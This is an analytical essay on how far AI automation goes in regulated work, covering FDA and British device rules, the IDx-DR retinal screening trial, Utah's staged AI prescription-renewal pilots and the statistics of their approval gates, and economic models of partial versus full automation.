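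Whether software is regulated still depends partly on urgency. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts can escape regulation, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. The FDA also worries about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the agency still supports this concern with a single 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute.

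These conditions give companies a reason to keep a clinician in the decision. A company whose software advises doctors may avoid FDA review entirely, while one whose software gives the same advice directly to patients may need it. The exemption depends on what the software is intended to do, so a company can qualify without showing that busy doctors check the reasoning. The statute creates this incentive, so better models would not remove it. The incentive is much weaker in imaging, where software counts as a device whether it assists or decides, and 42 of the 49 devices in Magrabi's study worked from images.

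### Generative AI and the FDA's risk grid

Users can ask generative AI software almost any question, and a conversation that starts with general information can end with instructions. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that it is not guidance and changes no policy.

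*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) places each function on a grid. One axis has four steps: giving information, directing someone towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The other axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause. IDx-DR would probably be on the second step, because it directs a referral and takes no action itself.

Some examples in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's summary, are surprising if one expects a simple ladder. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks as less risky on the grid than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice on adjusting insulin ranks high even though the software only provides information, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower its rank. If the FDA adopted this approach,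 companies might find it easier to automate minor treatments completely than to sell patients advice about dangerous ones, which would probably lead to cases being split by severity.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch tests one version on one population, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, criticises the same general shift, arguing that the agency has a poor record of monitoring products after approval and intervening in time. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

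Kim's objection seems stronger for autonomous devices than for assistive ones. A clinician who reads every scan may notice that the software has started to miss tumours. Without her, the first sign of a problem may be a patient who becomes ill. The discussion paper suggests regular sampling by independent clinicians. However, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the discussion paper does not specify how much evidence or monitoring each part of the grid would require, and that formal policy may be months or years away.

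### The British review

Under British law, developers gain less by keeping a clinician involved. According to *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025), a government summary, software is a medical device if it has a medical purpose and fits the legal definition. Manufacturers of low-risk devices declare their own compliance, and independent bodies assess the others.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published 44 recommendations for changing this system in September 2026. The government accepted all of them on 6 October (Gowling WLG, *AI In Healthcare*, 2026), but the law has not changed yet (Burges Salmon, *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring*, 2026). One recommendation is for clearer rules on when low-risk decision support is not a device, according to the trade association techUK's response, *Safe, Fast and Trusted*.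 This would bring Britain closer to the American exemption.

Other recommendations could make it easier to grant autonomy gradually. The Commission proposes staged authorisation, in which patients get access to a product under controlled conditions while evidence builds up. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* describes a related proposal for AI "L plates", named after the signs on British learner drivers' cars, under which professionals would closely supervise a new model before wider use. Regulators could also approve some kinds of update in advance, so that manufacturers would not need a new review for each one.

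It is unclear what level of autonomy devices could reach by this route. The Commission's call for evidence from the public and the health sector received 761 responses. According to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, a main finding was that human oversight must remain and that AI should augment clinical decision-making without replacing it. If oversight means a human in the loop, a device could never decide alone, however good the evidence for it. If it means a human on the loop, a device that completed a probationary stage could treat patients while staff monitored the results.

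### Screening for diabetic retinopathy

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can eventually lead to blindness. It often has no early symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, but many miss them. IDx-DR is software that lets an ordinary clinic do the screening. In April 2018 it became the first AI system that the FDA authorised to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. Its inventor, Michael Abramoff, founded the company that sells it.

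A member of the clinic's staff photographs both eyes with a special camera. The software checks the quality of the images and asks for new ones if they are poor. It then reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient does not and should come back in 12 months. If the photographs are still unusable after further attempts, including with drops to widen the pupils, the clinic refers the patient to a specialist.

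This is case splitting, but only poor images go to a person automatically. A clear photograph with borderline signs of disease gets a definite result, and the clinic cannot tell from that result that the case was borderline.

The pivotal trial, which Abramoff and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018, enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 American primary care sites. Existing clinic staff with no experience of retinal imaging took the photographs after four hours of training. For comparison, experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded a more detailed set of images of the same eyes, without seeing the software's results.

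The researchers could compare the software's results with the experts' grading for 819 participants. The software detected 173 of the 198 participants who had more than mild retinopathy (87%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (90%). It produced a result for about 96% of the people whose eyes the experts could grade. These figures met targets that the researchers had agreed with the FDA beforehand.

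The design was unusually good for a study of medical AI, because it tested the whole procedure with its intended users carrying it out. But it did not compare the software with ordinary eye doctors, so it cannot show whether patients would be safer with a human reader. The software missed 25 people who needed a referral. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so screening a year later would catch many such cases in time if the patients came back.

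Clinics had screened few patients this way by June 2023, five years after authorisation. In a 2023 *NEJM AI* study of American insurance claims, Wu and colleagues found 15,097 claims up to that month for autonomous retinal screening with IDx-DR and its competitors. About 38 million Americans have diabetes, so even if the study missed nine claims out of ten, clinics had used these systems to screen well under 1% of that group. Use may have grown since then.

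### Why few autonomous devices followed

The FDA has authorised over 1,200 AI-enabled devices, according to Kim, and annual authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024. Very few make a diagnosis alone. Competing retinal systems followed IDx-DR, and in Europe the company Oxipit obtained approval in 2022 for software that reports on chest X-rays it finds normal and leaves the rest to radiologists. Utah is running a pilot in which AI renews some prescriptions. Most other devices, including the AI tested in large mammography trials, work alongside a clinician.

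Part of the reason is technical. Retinopathy screening involves looking for one disease in one kind of image, experts agree on how to grade it, and a patient with a doubtful result can safely wait until the next month to see a specialist. A chest scan might show a tumour, a fracture, a blood clot or hundreds of other things. Software that can rule out only the clot saves a radiologist little time, because she still has to examine the whole scan. This obstacle should shrink as general models learn to read entire scans.

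Payment depends less on how good the AI is than on billing codes and insurers' decisions. The American Medical Association (AMA) has accepted 43 billing codes for AI services, but most AI codes begin as temporary ones while doctors collect data on their use, as AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* explains. The codes listed for 2025 in AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* were all temporary and for augmentative software. Having a code doesn't guarantee payment. Discoveries in Health Policy (2022) found that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, classed an autonomous service for detecting bone fractures as "not payable" for hospital outpatients.

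The incentive to buy autonomous software also depends on whose income it replaces. A primary care clinic that buys a retinal system can bill for a test it previously sent elsewhere. But a radiology practice that lets software read scans alone may lose the fee for reading them, so it has more reason to buy a tool that helps its radiologists work faster.

Liability discourages manufacturers from offering autonomous AI more than it discourages clinics from using it. *Finding a Safe, Efficacious, and Ethical Path Through the Development Process* (Abramoff, Tobey and Char) defines autonomous AI partly by its creator's assumption of medical liability. A manufacturer that calls the same software assistive can argue that the doctor made the final decision. It may therefore prefer the lower level even if its software is accurate enough to work without a doctor.

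Evidence is a further expense, and the first company in a field bears most of it. IDx-DR had no comparable predecessor, so its maker had to show from scratch that the system was safe and effective. Later retinal systems could use the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Kim reports that 96% of AI devices have taken this route. In a field where every existing device is assistive, a company can cheaply add another assistive device, but an autonomous one would probably need a new trial. This could keep the field at partial automation long after the software was good enough for autonomy, because no company would want to pay for evidence that its rivals could then rely on.

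The retinal systems have largely overcome these obstacles. They have FDA authorisation, a permanent billing code, a published trial and, for IDx-DR, a manufacturer that accepts liability. Their low use suggests that practical demands matter too. A clinic has to buy a camera, train staff and fit the test into visits, and a small practice that sees a few patients with diabetes each week may never earn back what it spent.

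## How a system is allowed to move up a level

The FDA relied on one trial when it let IDx-DR screen patients without a doctor. Some regulators now grant autonomy in steps, an approach called staged release. At first a person approves every case before it takes effect. If the results are good enough, the system acts first and people check every case afterwards. If those results are good too, people check only a sample. The evidence a system must produce to move to the next stage is called a gate.

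The first gate matters most, because once a system has passed it, errors reach people before anyone can correct them. Later review still helps when harm is slow. A doctor who finds a mistaken blood pressure prescription after three days can usually phone the patient in time, but a bank may never recover a mistaken payment it finds that late.

### Utah's prescription pilot

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive particular state rules so that a company can test an AI product. In January 2026 the telehealth company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions under such an arrangement. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025.

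A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent dose, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms and changes in her health. It either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose, and the patient or pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point.

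*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192 drugs on the original list, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict, since the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally adjust using blood tests, and the Office proposed in the same memorandum requiring a blood test for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone. The Office has since removed two drugs, the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and the sedative butalbital.

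The signed agreement set out three phases:

| Phase | Review by physicians | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients |
| 2 | Every renewal, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients |
| 3 | 5–10% of renewals each month | Ongoing |

The agreement counted the 250 patients across all medications. Some early press reports, such as Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, gave the figure as 250 for each class, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later adopted similar terms. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in it. The Office must still approve the move.

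This made the requirement for entering phase 2 much stricter. Under the old rule, 250 patients could have been enough to move all 192 drugs to phase 2, little more than one per drug. If the new groups match the agreement's drug classes, of which there are at least nine, moving the whole list will take at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions.

Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase 1, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026, and the pilot could not continue without a new decision by the Office.

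### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises early results that Utah published in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who judged 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious. Overall, the AI and the physicians agreed on about 85% of cases.

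Doctronic publicizes a higher figure, 97%, which appears to come from a second review. When the first physician did not approve a renewal, a second one looked at it, and Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two approved in 97% of cases. Counting either physician's approval as agreement can only raise the figure.

In some newer pilots, Utah requires at least 95% agreement with physicians before they can stop reviewing prescriptions in advance. Doctronic would meet that requirement with the 97% figure but not the 91% figure. The terms of its own pilot list the agreement rate as a benchmark but set no minimum.

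In slides for the medical licensing board titled State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the state defends the results by saying that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects near-perfect agreement, but it doesn't show that the renewals were safe, because the reviewers judged them on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient doesn't know her kidneys are failing, the AI and the physician may both approve a drug she should stop taking.

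Her full medical record might reveal the problem. In its memorandum, the Office accepts that such records matter most for chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats, but it chose to encourage patients to share their records rather than require them to. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a requirement could exclude many of the people the service is meant to help. The Office also points out that doctors often approve ordinary renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent tests.

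About three months after the launch, the Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its status page for the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying at most "minor-to-moderate risk". The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

The pilot is also small. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports, using figures Doctronic gave the state, that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. That is about a quarter, far below the 72% in the May results, possibly because the 72% leaves out people who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that was not on the list.

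### What 250 cases can prove

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that rarely makes serious errors will often get through 250 cases without one. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The conventional upper limit on *p* is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

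(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean cases | Upper limit on the rate of serious errors |
|---|---|
| 250 (phase 1) | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 (phases 1 and 2) | 0.24%, or about 1 in 420 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A system that makes a serious error in one of every 1,000 renewals has a 78% chance of completing phase 1 without making any. Over 100,000 renewals, it would make about 100 serious errors. Ruling out an error rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 renewals without a serious error, and at the pace of the pilot's first nine months, Doctronic would need more than 37 years to complete that many.

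Even these limits are optimistic, because they assume that reviewers catch every error. If physicians notice only half of the errors, perhaps because they have stopped checking carefully, the limit supported by 250 apparently clean cases rises to 2.4%. The cases are also unevenly spread across drugs. A clean run of 250 heart and blood pressure renewals might consist mostly of a few very common drugs, and would then provide almost no evidence about the rare ones.

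A defender of the pilot could reply that phase 1 only has to show that the AI is safe enough for phase 2, rather than safe enough to work alone forever. In phase 2, physicians still review every renewal and can contact the patient if they find a mistake. This reply seems right, and it means the second gate, after which most renewals get no review, should require much more evidence than the first.

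Phase 3 would be slow to reveal a problem. If physicians check 10% of renewals at random, about ten serious errors will have happened, on average, by the time they see the first. If they check 5%, it will be about 20. Complaints and reports of harm might reveal a problem sooner, but a patient who slowly gets worse on an outdated dose may not realise there is anything to report.

The number of error-free cases a system needs before it moves up a level depends on how much harm an error could do. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a Utah pilot in which AI writes new prescriptions for acne, choosing from eight creams and gels. A physician approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients and reviews the prescriptions for the next 400 after they are issued, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). A hundred error-free cases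 leave an upper limit of 3% on the error rate, which may be acceptable when the most likely side effects are redness and peeling.

Utah has not always matched its thresholds to the risk. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medication and has to watch for signs of suicidal thinking, has the same thresholds of 250 and 1,000 that Doctronic started with. This suggests that Utah chose round numbers rather than calculating how much harm would be acceptable.

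### The objections and Utah's replies

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it had started. They argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Its main reason was that a physician was still approving every renewal. It added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the AI asks the questions a doctor would ask. The physician's approval was a good reason not to stop phase 1, but it doesn't help decide whether phase 2 should ever begin. The board also weakened its own argument by comparing the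 AI with a careful reassessment that many patients do not get from their doctors.

In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the board that agreement rates do not by themselves show that the AI is safe to use independently. The arithmetic above supports this point. The college also asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence, including on whether the AI misses clinically important problems. The state has begun an independent evaluation of Doctronic's reported data, which could show whether the company counted correctly, but finding out whether patients stayed well would require following up with them.

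Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy at Stanford, was also concerned that the contract left Doctronic's accountability for injuries unclear, TechTarget reports. In May the Office proposed removing a clause from Doctronic's terms of service under which the company could not be held liable for malpractice. It also wanted to stop the company from applying a damages cap, which could be as low as $200, to renewal decisions.

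Patients can still sue, but it is less clear which professional rules still apply to the doctors whose names go on the prescriptions. The Office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians as "untouched". But in the agreement, the state promises not to enforce several professional conduct rules against a doctor who relies on the AI and whose only role is to be the named prescriber.

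Mello's other concern was scope creep, in which approval for one narrow use quickly leads to much wider use. Utah has since gone from renewals to new prescriptions and asked the licensing board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. But the conditions have become stricter in some ways. Nolla met the board before its pilot was approved, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Mello considers most of Doctronic's drugs low risk, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, and the state now lists her among its advisers.

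### Change plans and autonomy certificates

The evidence from a staged release applies to the version of the system that physicians reviewed. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had found many of its escalations too cautious. That might well help patients, but the tuned version would approve cases that the reviewed version sent to a doctor.

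For medical devices, the FDA deals with this problem through predetermined change control plans. Congress authorised them in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one and what counts as a pass, and assesses the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided the new version passes the tests. The maker of a retinal screening system, for example, might plan to support a second camera if accuracy on a fixed set of photographs stays above an agreed figure.

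Change plans make it easier to improve a device, but the changes must stay within its intended use. Software that marks suspicious areas for a radiologist could therefore become more accurate under a plan, but it would almost certainly need a new application before it could clear scans on its own.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates, which would directly address whether a system may move up a level. In Utah, such a certificate could have kept Doctronic's AI at the level where a physician approves each renewal until an evaluator with no stake in the result was satisfied. Instead, Doctronic's own physicians produced the early data, and the Office that judges the data has a mandate both to protect the public and to foster innovation.

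An outside evaluator could also choose the cases used to test the AI. A dangerous combination of drugs may turn up only once in thousands of ordinary renewals, but an evaluator could present the AI with 250 such cases in an afternoon and find some weaknesses far sooner than by waiting for them to appear. The test would not give the error rate in practice unless the evaluator also knew how often each kind of dangerous case occurs, and it would miss any danger that nobody had thought to include.

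Utah is considering something similar for the long term. One of the models in the state's slides would license AI roughly as states license doctors, with an FDA evaluation followed by a "digital residency" that the state monitors. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, also thinks that AI prescribers should have to meet rigorous standards like those for doctors, according to Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

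### Gates that open too easily and gates that never open

A gate is too easy if a system can pass it without being safe enough for the next level. Doctronic's first gate made this likely because it used few cases, set no pass mark, and relied on reviewers who worked for the company that wanted to pass. Utah's later rules fix some of these problems. In the pilots where AI diagnoses and treats patients, such as Nolla's, the state requires the system to catch every case that its rules tell it to stop or escalate, over hundreds of cases. A critical failure puts every case back under physician review, so a system that passed by luck can't keep its autonomy after such a failure.

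A condition for moving up a level can also block a system permanently, however well it performs. The American College of Physicians opposes autonomous renewals until there is independent evidence that they are safe and they come with "appropriate physician oversight". That phrase could mean that a physician approves every renewal, in which case the system can never move up, or only that physicians check a sample and respond quickly to problems. The British finding that human oversight must remain is ambiguous in the same way. Regulators who adopt a condition like this need to say which they mean.

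Too few people may use Doctronic for it to pass its revised gate. A Utah pilot can last at most three years, including extensions. At the rate of its first nine months, the AI will complete fewer than 2,400 renewals in that time, barely more than the 2,250 that nine groups would need if patients were spread evenly among them. Because patients won't be spread evenly, the less common groups could still be in phase 1 when the pilot ends, even if the AI makes no errors. Physicians would still be approving every renewal in those groups, although nobody had found that the AI needed them to.

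Regulators could avoid much of this by deciding beforehand what rate of serious error they would accept for each group of drugs, then using that rate to calculate how many cases are needed. If they accepted 3% for a group, 100 cases without a serious error would be enough. For blood thinners, where a mistake can cause a fatal bleed, the number might be too large for a small pilot to reach, and the company would know from the start that it needed a larger trial or a different kind of evidence.

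## The cost of removing the last human work

Even when a regulator allows a firm to remove a person from a task, doing so may not save money. The firm would have to make the AI accurate enough to work without her, and each gain in accuracy tends to cost more than the last. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) make the strongest economic case for lasting partial automation in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*. They argue that, because of these rising costs, partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, and not just a stage on the way to full automation.

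### Where a cost-cutting firm stops

A hospital that reads X-rays using only people pays for their time. If it adds AI, it pays for the AI and for the human work that remains:

cost with AI = *W* × [(1 − *δ*) + *δ*(1 − *s*)] + *κ*

Here *W* is what the task costs when people do all of it, *δ* is the share of the task that this kind of AI could do, *s* is the fraction of that share the AI takes over, and *κ* is the cost of the AI. Suppose people cost £100,000 a year, AI could do 60% of the work, and the hospital's system takes over 90% of that. The system then saves £54,000 of labour a year, so it is worth buying if it costs less than that.

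The cost *κ* covers engineers, training data and the computing needed to train and run the system. To measure how accuracy rises with this spending, Li and colleagues retrained an image-recognition model in 80 set-ups that varied the number of categories, the number of training images and the size of the model. Moving from a small set-up to a medium one took four times the data and 100 times the training computation. This raised the share of labour saved from 80% to 91% on a task with two categories, and from 35% to 75% on a task with 500.

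Converting accuracy into saved labour is the most original part of the model. Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose a doctor has to choose among eight equally likely diagnoses. She could reach the answer by halving the list three times. If the AI narrows the list to two, it has done two of the three halvings, and in the model this saves two-thirds of her time. In general:

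*s* = (*H*_task − *H*_AI) / (*H*_task − *H*_required)

*H*_task is the uncertainty at the start, *H*_AI is what remains after the AI has done its part, and *H*_required is what remains when the work is as accurate as a typical worker's. When *H*_AI falls to *H*_required, *s* equals 1 and no person has to do that part of the task.

Labour savings therefore rise in proportion to the uncertainty removed, but each further reduction in uncertainty costs more than the last. If every gain in accuracy up to the required level is worth its cost, the firm automates fully. If further gains start to cost more than the labour they save before accuracy reaches that level, the firm stops there and keeps people for the remaining work. If even a basic system costs more than it saves, the firm buys nothing.

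The link between uncertainty and time is weaker than the formula suggests. Li and colleagues rely on psychology experiments in which people's reaction times rose linearly with the uncertainty of a choice, but times can rise linearly and still include a fixed amount that every choice takes. A radiologist has to open the scan, read the patient's history and sign the report even if the AI has left her only two possibilities. Because of this fixed time, partial automation would save less than the model predicts, and a firm would gain more by removing the person entirely.

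### Eleven per cent or nearly everything

Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 tasks that American workers in 263 occupations do at least partly by eye. To estimate a typical worker's accuracy on each task, they asked 3,778 people how often workers make mistakes, and got about ten answers per task on average. They call these respondents domain experts, but recruited them through an online survey platform in late 2023, and the main requirements were two years of work experience and familiarity with the occupation. OpenAI's GPT-4o then estimated how many separate judgements and categories each task involved, and five researchers checked its estimates.

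These inputs are rough, and the argument is sensitive to them. It depends on how much more 99.9% accuracy costs than 99%, and few people could say from memory whether their colleagues are 99% or 99.9% accurate.

The results depend heavily on how many firms use the same AI system. The table shows the share of pay for this visual work that falls under each outcome.

| Who shares the system | Partial automation | Full automation | Not worth automating |
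|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 8.4% | 2.4% | 89.2% |
| The whole US economy | 3.8% | 95.8% | 0.4% |

The paper's best-known figure, that about 11% of this pay is worth automating, comes from the first row. Most of that 11% is partial automation, which fits the argument, but no automation is by far the most common outcome in that row. In the second row, where all users share the cost of development, almost everything is fully automated. Partial automation is not the most common outcome in either row, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that firms often end up with it.

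Li and colleagues describe economy-wide sharing as an upper limit and sharing within an industry as more realistic in the near term. But sharing within a fairly narrow industry group already makes 96.7% of the pay worth automating. Where partial automation is the best choice at that scale, the AI does 93% of the visual work on average, so people keep very little of the task even if partial automation lasts.

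Regulated organisations are probably closer to the second row than the first. Few banks train their own language models, and many depend on the same few suppliers. Hospitals mostly buy software that the maker also sells to many other hospitals. Still, some costs recur with every buyer. Each hospital has to connect the software to its records, test it on its own scanners and patients, and train staff. Li and colleagues' economy-wide figure barely accounts for such costs, so it probably overstates how much full automation would pay.

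The number of categories in a task also affects whether full automation is profitable. With sharing at the industry level, AI could profitably take over about 24% of the work of airport security screeners, nearly all of it through full automation, because their visual tasks involve few categories. Zoologists' two visual tasks involve more than 250 categories each, so only partial automation of them is profitable. Retinal screening and chest scans differ in a similar way.

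All of these results concern computer vision, and even with economy-wide sharing, this work accounts for less than 4% of American pay. Li and colleagues expect the same logic to hold for language models, whose returns also diminish as developers spend more. That seems only partly right. A bank usually rents a language model and pays by use, so it already shares development costs with a great many other customers. The entropy formula also needs a fixed list of possible answers, which a credit officer doesn't have when asking an electrician about four months without income.

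According to a footnote in the paper, very large models would "trivially achieve full automation" on tasks of reasonable complexity. The largest model in the experiments had only 88 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than current general-purpose models have.

### A toy calculation

A simpler formula shows what the argument needs in order to survive cheaper AI. The numbers here are an illustration and do not describe any real firm. Suppose a firm leaves a share *r* of the work to people, and its total cost is

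cost = *k*/*r* + *Lr*

*L* is what it would cost to have people do everything, and *k* sets how expensive the AI is. Halving the human share doubles the AI bill. The cost is lowest where the slope of the curve is zero:

−*k*/*r*² + *L* = 0, which gives *r* = √(*k*/*L*)

With *L* = 100, the cheapest arrangements are:

| *k* | Share left to people | AI cost | Labour cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
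| 1 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.04 | 2% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1 | 1 | 2 |

At *k* = 1, the firm has no reason to cut the human share from 10% to 5%, because it would pay 10 more for AI to save 5 on labour. If AI becomes 100 times cheaper, the human share falls only tenfold, to 1%. The share never reaches zero, so if this formula were complete, the firm would always keep some human labour.

This account is incomplete if the firm can tolerate some errors. Suppose it accepts errors in 2% of the work. When *k* falls to 0.04, the cheapest human share is 2%, and the firm can leave that 2% undone or done badly. At *k* = 0.01, it would pay 0.5 for an AI that gets 98% right and employ no one. Some tolerance is normal, since people make mistakes too, and Li and colleagues set the required accuracy at a typical worker's level.

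How much work stays with humans also depends on how steeply AI costs rise as the human share shrinks. If halving that share multiplied the AI bill by 16 instead of 2, a hundredfold fall in AI costs would reduce the share only by a factor of about 2.5. A firm facing such costs might keep people for a long time, provided it could not tolerate the errors they prevent.

### How fast AI is getting cheaper

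Li and colleagues hold wages and the prices of computing and data fixed. Their model shows where firms would stop automating at one set of prices, but not whether that plateau would be stable.

A study by the research group Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given score on a set of benchmarks has dropped about 13-fold a year (summarised in Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent in under 18 months. At a 13-fold annual fall, *k* in the toy calculation would go from 1 to 0.04 in about 15 months.

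It is uncertain how fast prices will fall, but the toy result does not depend much on the rate. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls fastest at first, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates, which range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to a thousandfold a year at some levels of performance. Even at threefold a year, *k* would reach 0.04 in about three years.

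A more serious objection is that the price of a benchmark answer is only part of what a firm pays. Engineers' wages do not fall 13-fold a year, and neither does the cost of testing a system for a regulator. The consultancy McKinsey estimates that an agent's task can use about 1,000 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text by which suppliers charge for AI, as a chat about code, and that about 60% of the task's cost goes on checking and repairing the first answer. CNA's *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says* reports that banks' spending on tokens could easily reach 20% of their labour costs.

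This partly supports Li and colleagues. An agent that keeps checking its own work uses more tokens to become more accurate, and most of the money goes on improving its answer after the first attempt. But a bank that spends more in total may also be automating more work, so a rising bill doesn't show that automation is no longer worth the money.

Also, prices can fall only for work that some AI can already do. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. The six included the two that lead its capabilities index, but none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Capability, rather than price, was still the obstacle to automating work at that standard.

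### When the remaining human step becomes more valuable

So far the human work has been a leftover that shrinks as AI improves, but it might instead become more valuable. The economist Michael Kremer showed how in a 1993 model named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, one bad step can ruin the whole product, so the qualities of all the steps multiply.

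Suppose a loan assessment has ten steps and the bank gets each one right 95% of the time. It gets the whole assessment right only about 60% of the time, because 0.95^10 is about 0.60. If AI raises nine of the steps to 99%, the bank gets 87% of assessments right. Raising the tenth step, done by the credit officer, to 99% would then add about 3.7 correct assessments per 100, compared with about 2.5 without AI. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor as saying that automating some steps "increases the value of the remaining human links" in the chain.

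*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) also accounts for how workers divide their time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. An officer who no longer has to add up bank statements can have a longer conversation with the electrician. To replace her in that conversation, an AI would have to outperform an officer who concentrates on it, which is harder than outperforming one who fits it in between nine other steps. Under these conditions, workers' income can rise even as AI takes over some of their tasks. Forecasts that only add up the tasks AI can do will therefore overstate how many people it displaces.

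The officer gets more time for each customer only if the bank lets her keep it. The bank might instead give her ten times as many applications and the same few minutes for each. Automation would then plateau with a person still speaking to every applicant, but without the improvement in quality that was supposed to make her worth keeping.

The multiplication also strengthens the case for replacing a person who does her step poorly. If nine steps are nearly perfect and the officer gets one case in ten wrong, replacing her with something better gains the bank more than it would have when the other steps were less reliable. The O-ring argument is therefore a reason to keep a person only while she does the step better than the AI would.

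*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps in which AI can run several neighbouring steps as a chain. It shows that giving AI a step that people do better can be the cheapest choice if the step belongs to such a chain. The officer might be better at asking about the missing months, but if the agent handles everything before and after, the bank has to pause the process and wait for her. It may prefer to let the agent send a standard question. Demirer and colleagues found that existing use fits this idea, since AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the steps next to it.

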